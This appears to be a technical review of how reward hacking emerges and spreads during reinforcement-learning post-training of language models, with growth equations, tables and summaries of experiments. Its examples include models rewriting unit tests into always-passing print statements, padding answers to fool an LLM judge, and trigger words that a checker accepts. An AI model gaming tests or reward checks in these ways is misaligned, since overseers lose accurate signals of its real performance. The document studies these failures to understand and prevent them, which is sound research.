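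Resets do not always make hacking worse. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and scored the summaries with a separate, stronger reward model. With resets, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for GRPO with a fixed reference. No single value of β matched this, even though resetting the reference has the same theoretical optimum as weakening the penalty. They attribute the improvement to long training between resets, which moved the policy into flatter regions, where small parameter changes affect the reward less and the reward model was more accurate. The tilt formula can't capture this because it describes only the optimum and takes the reward as given.

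### Heavy-tailed rewards

The threshold also assumes that extreme rewards are rare enough for the average of exp(r/β) to be finite. This assumption fails for every β if the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential. The exponential tilt then doesn't exist, and no penalty strength gives a finite threshold.

Kwa and colleagues prove that under a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction raises the probability of rewards above t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average. For example, suppose the reference model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t². If the policy produces rewards above one million in one response out of 100,000, its average rises by at least about 10. The reference model produces such rewards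 with a probability of one in a trillion, so the divergence is about 0.00001 × ln(10,000,000), or 0.00016. Even at β = 100, the KL penalty is less than 0.02 points.

Such a policy behaves like the base model almost all the time, so the true quality of its responses can stay near the base level while its measured reward becomes very high. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. However, they also prove that weakening the penalty makes the optimal policy's true quality grow without bound if the reward is true quality plus an independent error, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit. They think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

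They examined two reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models overrated. A policy that used the best such sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

Heavy tails are not the main danger for most of the exploits considered so far. Pass-or-fail rewards are bounded, and with a reward range of R the tilt can shift the log-odds by at most R/β. On-policy training would also almost never sample a response with a probability of one in a trillion, and GRPO's normalization caps the advantage of any sampled response. The theorem is more worrying for unbounded scores and for training methods that use raw rewards.

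### Collapse despite a penalty

Researchers disagree about whether a KL penalty stops a policy from concentrating on one behavior. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalized optimum gives every action a nonzero probability if the reference policy does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves that the optimum puts nearly all the probability on one strategy when the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty coefficient β.

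Both results are correct, because a nonzero probability can still be negligible. In the two-arm model, an exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts ends at 99% when Δ/β is 11.5. When the ratio is 20, ordinary behavior makes up about two rollouts in a million. Huang and colleagues also report that GRPO runs with a KL penalty eventually lost accuracy abruptly, just like runs without one. They measured the loss of reasoning strategies, not hacking.

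*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that a KL penalty only opposes it. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If the reward is flawed, an exploit's initial rarity might then no longer limit its spread. If the exploit and ordinary behavior count as two outcomes worth 3.5 and 1.1 points, the exploit's target share is 76%, whatever its initial frequency.

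### Correcting the reward before tilting

Another approach is to correct the reward where the tilt would do the most damage. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider a model that produces bad outputs with a small probability and a judge that overrates those outputs by a margin γ. They assume enough optimization pressure for the bad outputs to dominate. In the notation used here, that condition includes the dominance threshold, γ ≥ β ln((1−p0)/p0).

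Experts can label some outputs to correct the judge, but a sample from the original model will rarely contain the bad ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues instead sample from the distribution that training against the current judge would produce, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs with a total probability of 0.1%. Their bounds imply that about 1,500 labels chosen this way would find all of them with 95% probability. If the samples came from the original model, even 71,000 labels would very probably leave about a dozen or more bad outputs uncorrected. The calculation assumes that each label corrects the judge only on the labeled output. In the paper's experiments on clinical notes and sycophancy, the method reduced reward hacking where labeling ordinary samples did not.

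Zhu and colleagues change the penalty instead of the reward, multiplying the KL coefficient β by each sample's raw reward. Low-scoring images can therefore change freely, while high-scoring ones stay closer to the original model. This sped up training with little loss of image quality. For a language model, the same rule would restrain legitimate successes as much as exploits that receive full reward.

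### Experiments that varied the penalty

Li and colleagues ran the most controlled test, using a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. The checker accepted the correct answer and one designated wrong answer for each of 64 problems. In the base model, the wrong answer's share of the accepted probability (the hack fraction) averaged 12.8%. When each wrong answer was valid on only one problem, training without a penalty lowered the hack fraction by 10.4 percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 kept the hack fraction at its base-model level, as the filter property predicts, and so preserved an exploit that training would otherwise have suppressed. It also cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

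A penalty helped in other settings. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen models on mathematics problems with a language-model judge, which the models learned to exploit by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The table shows the models' true accuracy on test problems. Gradient regularization, the paper's own method, penalizes large gradients instead of distance from a reference.

| Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
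|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger model collapsed without the penalty and reached a useful result with it. With a rule-based reward that was harder to exploit, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%.

The KL penalty has a similar benefit in image models. Zhu and colleagues compile results for Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for image generators. With the penalty, text accuracy was 92% rather than 93%, while a measure of human preference that the training did not reward was 0.95 rather than 0.58.

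*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept the KL coefficient β for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that stronger penalties kept the model closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The paper's own method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak true reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites an earlier finding that, at the same KL distance, an explicit penalty raised measured reward but not true reward. It suggests that stopping early at a chosen KL distance often works about as well as the penalty.

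These experiments compare final scores or how reward changes with distance from the reference policy. None of them measures when a rare exploit starts to take over at several values of β, so the prediction that the penalty's effect jumps from slightly delaying takeover to preventing it remains untested. A direct test could repeat Prime Intellect's rare-word runs with penalties above and below the calculated threshold.

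## Competition between the exploit and legitimate skill

The growth laws and the dominance threshold mostly treat the reward gap Δ as a constant, but Δ shrinks as the policy improves at the real task. An exploit can therefore fail to take over because legitimate skill has removed its advantage.

### An advantage that shrinks with skill

Suppose that a correct solution and the exploit both earn 1 point, failures earn nothing, and honest attempts succeed with probability s. Ordinary behavior then earns s on average, so the reward gap is

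Δ = 1 − s

Under the plain gradient and the replicator law, the delay is proportional to 1/(1−s). Raising s from 0 to 50% doubles it.

GRPO responds more strongly because s also changes the standard deviation it divides by. The chance that a rollout earns the reward is q = p + (1−p)s, and the standard deviation is √(q(1−q)). With large groups, the exploit's log-odds follow

dz/dt = ηp(1−p) · (1−s)/√(q(1−q))

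When s is zero and p is 0.1%, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the exploit's advantage gap is 32. Raising s to 50% increases the standard deviation to 0.5 and reduces the advantage gap to 1. The smaller reward gap accounts for a factor of 2 in this 32-fold drop, and the larger standard deviation accounts for a factor of 16.

The next table gives the delay for an exploit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts while s stays fixed. GRPO and plain-gradient delays are both in units of 1/η steps, and the plain-gradient delays are for rewards of 0 and 1.

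| Honest success rate (s) | Reward gap | Initial advantage gap under GRPO | Delay, GRPO | Delay, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 63 | 1,013 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 9.5 | 124 | 1,023 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 3.0 | 346 | 1,126 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1,012 | 2,026 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.33 | 3,027 | 10,130 |

Even a 1% honest success rate doubles the delay under GRPO but barely changes it under the plain gradient. When s is well above p0, the GRPO delay is close to √(s/(1−s))/(ηp0), so it is inversely proportional to p0, as under the plain gradient. The square-root law therefore applies only to problems the model almost never solves honestly.

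Honest success also makes the takeover more abrupt. Raising s from 0 to 50% multiplies the delay by 16 but only doubles the width, so abruptness rises from 5.9 to 48.

Honest success lengthens the delay by a smaller factor when groups are small. With 16 rollouts per group, the delay is already about 270/η at s = 0 and is still about 1,000/η at s = 50%, which is about four times as long.

### The race between p and s

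If honest skill also improves, p and s change together. Let κ be the learnability of honest skill relative to the exploit, meaning how far its log-odds move for the same gradient signal. Following the gradient of q gives

dp/dt = (η/σ) · (1−s) · [p(1−p)]²

ds/dt = (κη/σ) · (1−p) · [s(1−s)]²

where σ is the standard deviation for GRPO and 1 for the plain gradient. The factor 1−s slows the exploit as skill grows. The factor 1−p slows skill as the exploit spreads, since the model makes fewer honest attempts to learn from.

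Dividing one equation by the other removes η and σ. The learning rate and GRPO's normalization therefore affect how fast the race runs but not its outcome. The remaining equation has an exact solution:

κ[H(p) − H(p0)] = H(s) − H(s0), with H(x) = ln(x/(1−x)) − 1/x

For small x, H(x) is close to −1/x. This gives a rough rule that the exploit wins the race if

p0 > κ·s0

If κ is 1, whichever behavior starts out more common wins, as in the earlier winner-take-all result for two equally rewarded modes. A rare exploit can beat a much more common legitimate skill only if that skill is hard to improve.

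For example, if p0 = 0.1% and s0 = 20%, honest successes are about 200 times as common as the exploit, so the rule puts the boundary at κ = 0.005. The table gives the large-group GRPO results.

| Relative learnability (κ) | Honest success rate when the exploit reaches half of rollouts | Delay (units of 1/η steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 510 |
| 0.001 | 24% | 540 |
| 0.005 | 59% | 750 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 2,400 |
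| 0.02 | over 99.9999% | effectively never |

Below the boundary, the exploit takes over while the model is still poor at the task, and skill then stops improving. Well above it, the model masters the task first, and the exploit stays near its initial frequency. It doesn't disappear, because it earns the same reward as a correct solution.

Skill can also improve quickly and then stop short of 100%. If it levels off at 60%, the exploit keeps a reward gap of 0.4 and still reaches half of the rollouts, about 1,200/η steps later. A developer might see a long period of legitimate progress, then a plateau, then the exploit taking over.

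If the exploit works only a fraction e of the time, the gap becomes e − s, so the exploit starts to decline once legitimate skill exceeds e.

### Changing the supply of honest reward

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested the effect of honest reward directly. They used GRPO to train two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode problems with Deng and colleagues' scoring rule and rewritable test function. On medium and hard problems, both models learned to replace the function's checks with print statements that always pass.

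When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never adopted the exploit. The Llama model solved fewer problems and still adopted it. Because easier problems differ in other ways too, Wu and Tang ran a second test that kept the problems the same and limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit in stages from 50 to 10 made the exploit take over earlier in both models. The race model predicts this, because discarding correct rollouts slows the growth of s.

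The early part of these runs doesn't fit a single exploit with a fixed success rate. From the first step, many rollouts rewrote the tests, but the rewritten tests contained real checks, which the models' own solutions failed. From roughly step 10 to step 25, the models mostly attempted honest solutions, and then the print-statement version of the exploit spread. When e is very low, e − s predicts the decline of the first version, but the bandit model needs another arm for the print-statement version.

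In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) varied how reliably an exploit earned reward. They trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted wrong answers if the response contained the trigger word "python". With a perfect checker, the training reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. When the trigger always worked, accuracy collapsed. When it worked 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models stopped using the trigger and learned almost normally.

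The race model predicts the 50% result, since honest skill can pass 50% early. The 80% result fits less well. One Qwen run headed toward collapse and then began to recover around step 100, even though a dominant exploit in the two-variable model leaves few honest attempts to recover from.

### Prime Intellect's task-difficulty runs

Prime Intellect also varied the difficulty of the visible task while rewarding the hidden word "silver". The prompt asked for a short text that met a list of rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The total reward was

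(1−w) · visible score + w · hidden score

where w is the weight on the hidden word. The company kept the prompts the same and changed only how the visible score was calculated.

| Visible score | Behavior of the visible score | Steps until the hidden reward reached 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
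| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest in the three runs where the visible score was nearly constant because the task was either impossible or trivial. Prime Intellect attributes this to competing gradients. Each rollout provides about one bit of information, which is whether it did better or worse than its group, and the parts of the reward compete to determine that bit. If the visible task offers nothing to learn, the hidden reward alone determines it.

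The shrinking gap of 1 − s can't explain these results. The two rewards are added together, so a response with "silver" gets an extra w however well it does on the visible task. Under the plain gradient, the two rewards also contribute separately to the update, so a strong visible signal doesn't weaken the hidden one.

GRPO's normalization creates competition between the exploit and legitimate skill. Suppose w is 0.3 and one response in a group of 16 contains "silver". If the visible scores are all equal, that response's advantage is 3.87. If they have a standard deviation of 0.15, its advantage averages about 2.2, so the word should initially spread 1.8 times more slowly. The slowest run in the table took twice as long as the fastest. Prime Intellect doesn't report w or the spread of visible scores for these runs, so this comparison shows only that the effect can be large enough to explain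 the gap between them. If the company's method skips the division by the standard deviation, Adam could produce a similar effect, because gradients from the visible task would shrink its steps.

In another run, the company added a rule against words containing the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, but the hidden word spread more readily. If the rule is one of ten equally weighted checks and w is 0.3, breaking it lowers the reward by at most 0.07 points, while the word adds 0.3. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so most responses would break the rule anyway, and using "silver" would lower the reward even less. According to Prime Intellect, the rule limited how high the visible score could climb, and the hidden reward was the only part left to improve.

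The table appears to show one run per design, so differences of a few steps may be noise, but the gap between 38 and 77 steps is less likely to be. An impossible task and a trivial one had the same effect. If honest success and the exploit shared a reward, as in the race, a trivial task would protect against the exploit because s would be close to 1. An easy task gives no such protection when the exploit earns a separate bonus.

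### Many environments and a general strategy

*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends this kind of race to many training environments. It analyzes when to expect training to produce a "reward-seeker", a model that habitually reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. Reward-seeking is broader than using an exploit, because a reward-seeker may solve the task honestly if the scorer rewards that.

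In each environment, the model's average reward is

(chance of reward-seeking) × (reward-seeking skill) + (chance of not reward-seeking) × (local skill)

The two conditional skills are the average reward when the model reasons about reward and the average reward when it doesn't. Local skill consists of habits that work in one environment. Both conditional skills have the same maximum, and each improves faster the more often the model uses it, at a rate that also depends on a parameter called learnability. Transfer determines how much progress in one environment carries over to others, with separate values for each skill and for the tendency to reason about reward.

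With one environment, reward-seeking can win in two ways. It can start with higher skill, as long as local skill doesn't catch up too quickly. Or it can start with no advantage but learn fast enough to gain one.

Adding environments has the same effect as raising the learnabilities, by an amount that depends on transfer. If reward-seeking transfers well and local habits hardly transfer, each new environment favors reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the boundary is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes.

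The race between p and s gives a similar result. Suppose that an exploit transfers perfectly between N equally weighted environments while honest skill doesn't transfer at all. The exploit is reinforced in all N environments at once, so it wins if N·p0 > κ·s0. With p0 = 0.1%, s0 = 20% and κ = 1, it wins only if N exceeds 200. If honest skill transfers equally well, the exploit loses this advantage. General skills such as arithmetic and debugging do transfer between tasks, a point made about arithmetic in a discussion under the post.

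The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that differ in similarity, starting conditions and learnability, and finds the same kind of boundary. These simulations assume that reward-seeking gives higher skill on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. They test whether the conclusion holds when environments vary, but they don't test whether language models satisfy the assumptions.

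The model assumes that improving one skill never improves the other, that transfer effects simply add up, that every rollout either is or isn't reward-seeking, and that a single number represents the whole tendency. The author calls these assumptions strong and unrealistic. A commenter adds that the model leaves out the effort needed to learn a skill. The author considers existing training runs too complicated to test the model on and proposes small experiments in which researchers can measure or set skill gaps and transfer.

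### The sign of J

So far, the checker has accepted every exploit and rejected every other failure. Rad and colleagues study a checker that makes random mistakes. It accepts correct solutions at the true-positive rate (TPR) and wrong ones at the false-positive rate (FPR). The difference is Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

J is the reward gap between correct and wrong solutions, which GRPO again divides by the standard deviation. Correct solutions spread if J is positive, wrong ones spread if it is negative, and the policy only drifts if it is zero. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate", because noise that leaves J positive slows learning but doesn't change where it ends.

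In their Python experiment, which used eight rollouts per prompt, the neutral and negative settings gave the small gain and the collapse described earlier. The positive settings all improved accuracy:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Final accuracy | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% | 3.2 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | 5.8 |
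| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | 8.0 |

The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because of the standard deviation. At the starting accuracy of about 13%, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 when the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are false positives. Learning should therefore be 2.3 times as fast with false negatives, and the measured gain was 1.8 times as large. The paper instead attributes the difference to its predicted convergence rates late in training, but those rates are better for a checker with no false negatives, which did worse here.

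The standard deviation also means that the paper's rule of thumb, that training with a checker at J = 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect checker, does not always hold. It holds when half of the solutions are correct and both error rates are 25%. If only 1% are correct, the same error rates make learning almost nine times slower at first than with a perfect checker.

### How an average J hides an exploit

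Rad and colleagues assume in their equations that every wrong mode has the same false-positive rate. An exploit breaks this assumption because the checker may accept it every time while rejecting all other wrong answers.

Suppose the checker accepts every correct solution, and one wrong answer in 1,000 is an exploit that always passes. The false-positive rate is then 0.1% and J is 0.999, so the checker is nearly perfect by both measures. If honest attempts succeed 1% of the time and hardly improve, the exploit has a reward gap of 0.99 and spreads. As it makes up more of the wrong answers, the false-positive rate climbs toward 100% and J falls toward zero. Wrong answers take over even though J stays positive at every step, since correct solutions always pass.

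The relevant gap for a particular exploit, e − s from the race, is between its acceptance rate and the average acceptance rate of everything else the model does. Averaging over all wrong answers instead mixes the exploit with failures that earn nothing.

Egashira and colleagues found that which wrong answers a checker accepts can matter more than how many it accepts at first. When their checker accepted a random half of wrong answers, a Qwen model still reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a perfect checker. When it accepted every answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, even though very few wrong answers contained the word at the start. In another test, the checker accepted answers close to the correct number. Accepting only those on one side of that number lowered the checker's initial error rate but made the model's final accuracy worse.

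Another set of experiments trained an OLMo model with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, one phrase per run. The phrases initially appeared in 5% to 15% of responses. Among phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers, the frequent ones caused a collapse and the rarer ones mostly died out. "Reason step by", which initially appeared in 12.8% of responses, led to a final reward of 0.02 because the model learned to repeat the prompt. "Let me verify", which appeared in 5.9%, left the reward at 0.89. The race model predicts this kind of boundary between phrases that take over and phrases that die out. With the base model's accuracy of 16%, the two runs would fit a κ between about 0.4 and 0.8, but two runs are too few to estimate it reliably.

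A positive J also doesn't always prevent collapse when errors are random. *Checking the Checkers* cites a Llama model whose training collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The review notes that no theory comparable to that of Rad and colleagues covers exploitable errors under GRPO. The race model covers only the simplest case, with one exploit and one honest skill.

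### Leaky tests that did not cause a takeover

Real test suites also accept some wrong programs every time, so they might cause takeovers too. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, preregistering the main analyses and thresholds before the data existed. Zhang used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One set of runs used MBPP's original tests, about three per task, as the reward. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each set of runs had five seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps.

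With the original tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger test set. This share hardly changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. On new problems, the model trained with the larger test set did only 0.2 percentage points better, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model and a Llama model. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set fell slightly for DeepSeek and stayed flat for Llama. It also did not grow in new 800-step runs of either model. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek, because the Llama runs had a roughly 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the full run.

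An audit of the Qwen runs confirmed real errors in 48% of these programs and attributed most of the other apparent errors to causes such as faulty tests. Many wrong programs still earned full reward.

Zhang relates the result to the theory of Rad and colleagues. The original tests still separate right programs from wrong ones on average, so J is positive and wrong programs shouldn't spread. The theory predicts that they will become rarer, but this happened in only one of the three models. The average also hides large differences between tasks. On the 77 tasks that a check before training had flagged as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs failed the larger test set, compared with 2% on the others.

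Equal rewards better explain why the share of wrong programs among rewarded ones stayed flat. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so both can become more common as failures decline, while their ratio stays about the same. The Llama results offer tentative support for this. By one estimate, wrong but rewarded programs rose by 0.155 percentage points per 100 steps as a share of all rollouts, while their share of rewarded programs did not rise.

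On the leakiest tasks, however, equal rewards are only part of the explanation. Only 15% of the groups with both passing and failing programs contained a correct solution. In the rest, every program with a positive advantage failed the larger test set. The two-arm model predicts that these programs will spread on such tasks, and the winner-take-all effect should favor the most common one.

The two-arm model may fail here because the wrong programs were many different behaviors. In the largest persistent source of errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, which suggests that training mostly rewarded existing errors instead of teaching a new strategy. A bug that passes on one task is usually useless on another, so rewarding it does little to strengthen any behavior the tasks share. The "python" trigger worked on every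 problem, and each success could make the next one more likely.

The experiment was also a fairly weak test of growth, since the Qwen model improved by less than three percentage points on new MBPP problems. A stronger experiment would add one wrong pattern that the original tests accept on every task, at the same initial frequency as the natural errors. If lack of transfer explains the flat share, the planted pattern should spread while the share of natural errors stays flat.

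## Spread from prompt to prompt and the prediction of onset

If every prompt had its own parameters, a rare exploit could hardly take over in a run of ordinary length. By default, Deng and colleagues train on 16 of their 992 problems per step, so each problem comes up about once every 62 steps. Their runs with the larger of two models averaged 193 steps, which gives each problem about three visits and 50 rollouts in total. An exploit with a probability of 0.1% per rollout would never appear on about 95% of the problems. It can take over that quickly only if reinforcing it on one prompt also makes it more likely on others.

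### Coupled equations

Let z_i be the exploit's log-odds on prompt i, and let M be the number of prompts. Under the plain gradient,

dz_i/dt = (η/M) · Σ_j K_ij · Δ_j · p_j(1−p_j)

The coupling K_ij measures how much an update that raises z_j also raises z_i. It is the inner product of the gradients of z_i and z_j, and the matrix of these values is called the tangent kernel. Li and colleagues use a version for any number of responses, which they trace partly to *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026).

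If K_ij is 1 for a prompt with itself and 0 otherwise, the prompts are separate bandits, each learning at 1/M of the usual speed. If every K_ij is 1, all the log-odds move together. With 992 identical prompts and a weak coupling of K_ij = 0.1 between different prompts, the exploit spreads about 100 times as fast as it would without coupling.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured the coupling between prompts in a three-billion-parameter model. The model had to decide whether a statement followed from a set of facts and rules, and training gave a fixed reward for answering "derivable" without a proof, even when that answer was false. Before training, an update on a problem with a derivable statement moved the verdict on an underivable problem 1.03 times as far, on average, as an update on another underivable problem did. This is close to full sharing, but the answers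 all began with the same kind of verdict, and an exploit that needs different code for each problem may transfer less.

They also saw the coupling in a coding model that labeled programs as correct or buggy. When they trained it only on buggy programs, it correctly labeled 92% of new buggy programs at step 10, compared with 26% when the training set also contained correct ones. By step 30, however, it labeled every correct program as buggy.

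Coupling also makes the average hack rate before training a poor guide to onset. Suppose all prompts are fully coupled. If the exploit starts at 0.11% on each prompt, the delay is about 920/(ηΔ) steps. If it starts at 10% on one prompt in 100 and at 0.01% on the rest, the average is the same, but the delay is about 1,750/(ηΔ) steps. The hack-prone prompts provide most of the push at first, but their push fades as the exploit nears 100% on them, when its share on the other prompts is still only about 1%. Without the hack-prone prompts, the delay would be about 10,000/(ηΔ) steps.

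### Migration between subpopulations

Population geneticists describe a similar situation with colonies that exchange migrants. Greven, Pfaffelhuber and colleagues (2014), in *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population*, use an equation that, without its noise term, reads

dx_i/dt = s·x_i(1−x_i) + m · Σ_j b_ij (x_j − x_i)

where x_i is the variant's share in colony i, s the strength of selection, m the strength of migration and b_ij the rate of exchange between two colonies.

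Migration carries copies of a variant from one colony to another, whereas an update to shared parameters shifts the log-odds of the exploit on other prompts. Suppose the exploit is at 50% on one prompt and 0.01% on another. If the prompts were colonies and 1% of the second colony were migrants from the first, the second colony's share would jump to about 0.5% in one generation. A shared update that adds 0.025 to the log-odds would raise it only to 0.01025%. Migration also holds back the colonies that are ahead and has no effect once all colonies have the same share, while coupled prompts keep pushing each other in the same direction even when their shares are equal.

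Greven and colleagues find that a sweep through several colonies takes about as long as one through a single population if migration is as strong as selection. Weaker migration adds a delay for each step between colonies. For example, if the migration coefficient is the square root of the selection coefficient (in their scaled units), one step lengthens the sweep by 25%. If migration is very rare, the variant nearly takes over its first colony before a successful migrant leaves, and the wait for that migrant is random. *Adaptation in structured populations and fuzzy boundaries between hard and soft sweeps* (Zheng and Wiehe, 2019) describes the total time in this case as highly unpredictable. Weak coupling between prompts has no such random wait, because every update on one prompt slightly changes the policy on the others.

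*Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations Under Strong Population Genetic Forces* (Feder, Pennings and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two kinds of sweep. In the first, a colony receives its beneficial variant from a neighbor. In the second, which is more likely when mutations are plentiful, each colony produces its own. An exploit that the model initially uses on only a few prompts should spread in the first way, from those prompts to others. If the model samples exploits on many prompts early on, different forms, such as different fake test functions, may become common on different prompts before one form replaces the others.

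### When sharing suppresses an exploit

The push from prompt j, Δ_j·p_j(1−p_j), equals p_j times the difference between the exploit's reward and the prompt's average reward. With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate V, that difference is 1−V where the checker accepts the exploit and −V where it rejects it. If all prompts have the same p, V and coupling, the exploit spreads only if the checker accepts it on a share of prompts greater than V. An exploit that works on half of the prompts would spread at a pass rate of 40% and decline at 60%.

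Li and colleagues derive a more general form of this threshold, which weights each prompt by its coupling and its probability of the exploit. In their multiplication experiment, they varied how many of the 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. The hack fraction fell well below the base model's 12.8% when no two problems shared one, and ended at 16.0% when all 64 did. The number of problems sharing an answer had no effect when each problem had its own copy of the model.

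The effect was much larger with sampled GRPO, where the hack fraction fell by 10.3 percentage points when the fewest problems shared a wrong answer and rose by 66.3 when the most did. The hack fraction began to rise when about 27% of the problems shared a wrong answer, compared with about 7% under plain gradient descent. The simple threshold would put both points higher, since the pass rate climbs toward 100%. The observed points were lower partly because the initial training had taught the model each wrong answer mainly on the problems that accepted it, so few rejections counted against that answer.

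Two fixes to a checker can thus have very different effects even if they remove the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer that all problems shared left accuracy 8 percentage points higher than removing the same number of unshared errors, and 38 points higher when the learning rate was higher. By this reasoning, wrong programs that pass only one task's tests should have become rarer in Zhang's experiment, but their share stayed flat.

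### A threshold in the number of problems

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) works out how sharing depends on the number of problems when models are trained to reward themselves. The model answers each problem several times, and every answer that agrees with the majority gets a reward. Such training often ends with the model giving the same answer to every problem, which Ding calls collapse.

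In Ding's model, each problem has two possible answers and a log-odds value z_i = u_i + λv. The term u_i belongs to the problem, v is a parameter that all problems share, and λ is its strength. With F(z) as the average push on a single problem and ⟨F⟩ as its mean over problems,

dz_i/dt = (η/M)·F(z_i) + ηλ²·⟨F⟩

The first term makes the model more confident in its current answer to problem i, and it shrinks as M grows. The second term moves all problems together and doesn't depend on M. If half of the problems lean each way, ⟨F⟩ is zero. But a small common shift then grows as long as most problems are undecided, which for three samples per problem means that the preferred answer has a probability below about 79%. With more problems, each takes longer to become confident, so the common shift has more time to grow. Collapse occurs above roughly

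M_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

problems, where δ is the size of the initial random shift and G is larger when the model starts out less certain.

In Ding's simulations, M_c was about 536 with λ = 0.1 and preferred answers that started at 62%. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered M_c from 5,750 to 60. Ding then trained a small transformer to compare two sums of digits. When the network's design removed the shared direction, none of 168 runs collapsed. After Ding put back a strong shared term, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

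Predicting collapse from the initial network worked less well. The best predictor ranked runs by risk fairly accurately, but it predicted the majority outcome correctly in only 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%. One reason is that the kernel changed during training. In one network, the effect of an update on its own problem grew 28-fold in the first pass through the data.

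For an exploit under a fixed reward, F becomes Δp(1−p), which is positive on every prompt where the exploit raises the reward. Contributions from different prompts therefore don't cancel, and there is no critical number of prompts. The shared term is larger once M exceeds about 1/λ², or 100 prompts for λ = 0.1. Beyond that point, adding prompts barely slows the exploit, while a skill that helps on only one problem keeps getting slower to learn.

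### How SimHack works

Measuring the kernel of a large model throughout training would take a lot of compute. Deng and colleagues instead use the outcomes of earlier runs to estimate how prompts affect each other. Their simulator, SimHack, builds on an idea from *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), which simulated how individual training examples change a model's loss.

For each prompt, SimHack tracks the probabilities of three behaviors: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It takes the starting probabilities from rollouts of the untrained model and stores them as two log-odds, one for a correct solution and one for a hack, each relative to anything else. Training adds an offset d to each of the two. At every simulated step, SimHack takes the next prompts in the training schedule and, for each prompt, draws G behaviors independently from its three probabilities. It then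 gives each simulated rollout a GRPO-style advantage based on its reward.

Every pair of a prompt and a behavior (correct or hack) has sender and receiver vectors. The sender vectors determine what a rollout passes on, and the receiver vectors determine how strongly it affects another pair. SimHack multiplies each rollout's advantage by its sender vectors, averages the results over the batch into two signals, e_A and e_B, and computes

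A = V_A · e_A and b = V_B · e_B

for each receiving pair, where V_A and V_B are its receiver vectors. The offsets then change by

g = A·d + b

where A is the multiplicative term and b the additive one. The simulator smooths g over recent steps, much as Adam averages gradients, and scales it by the learning rate.

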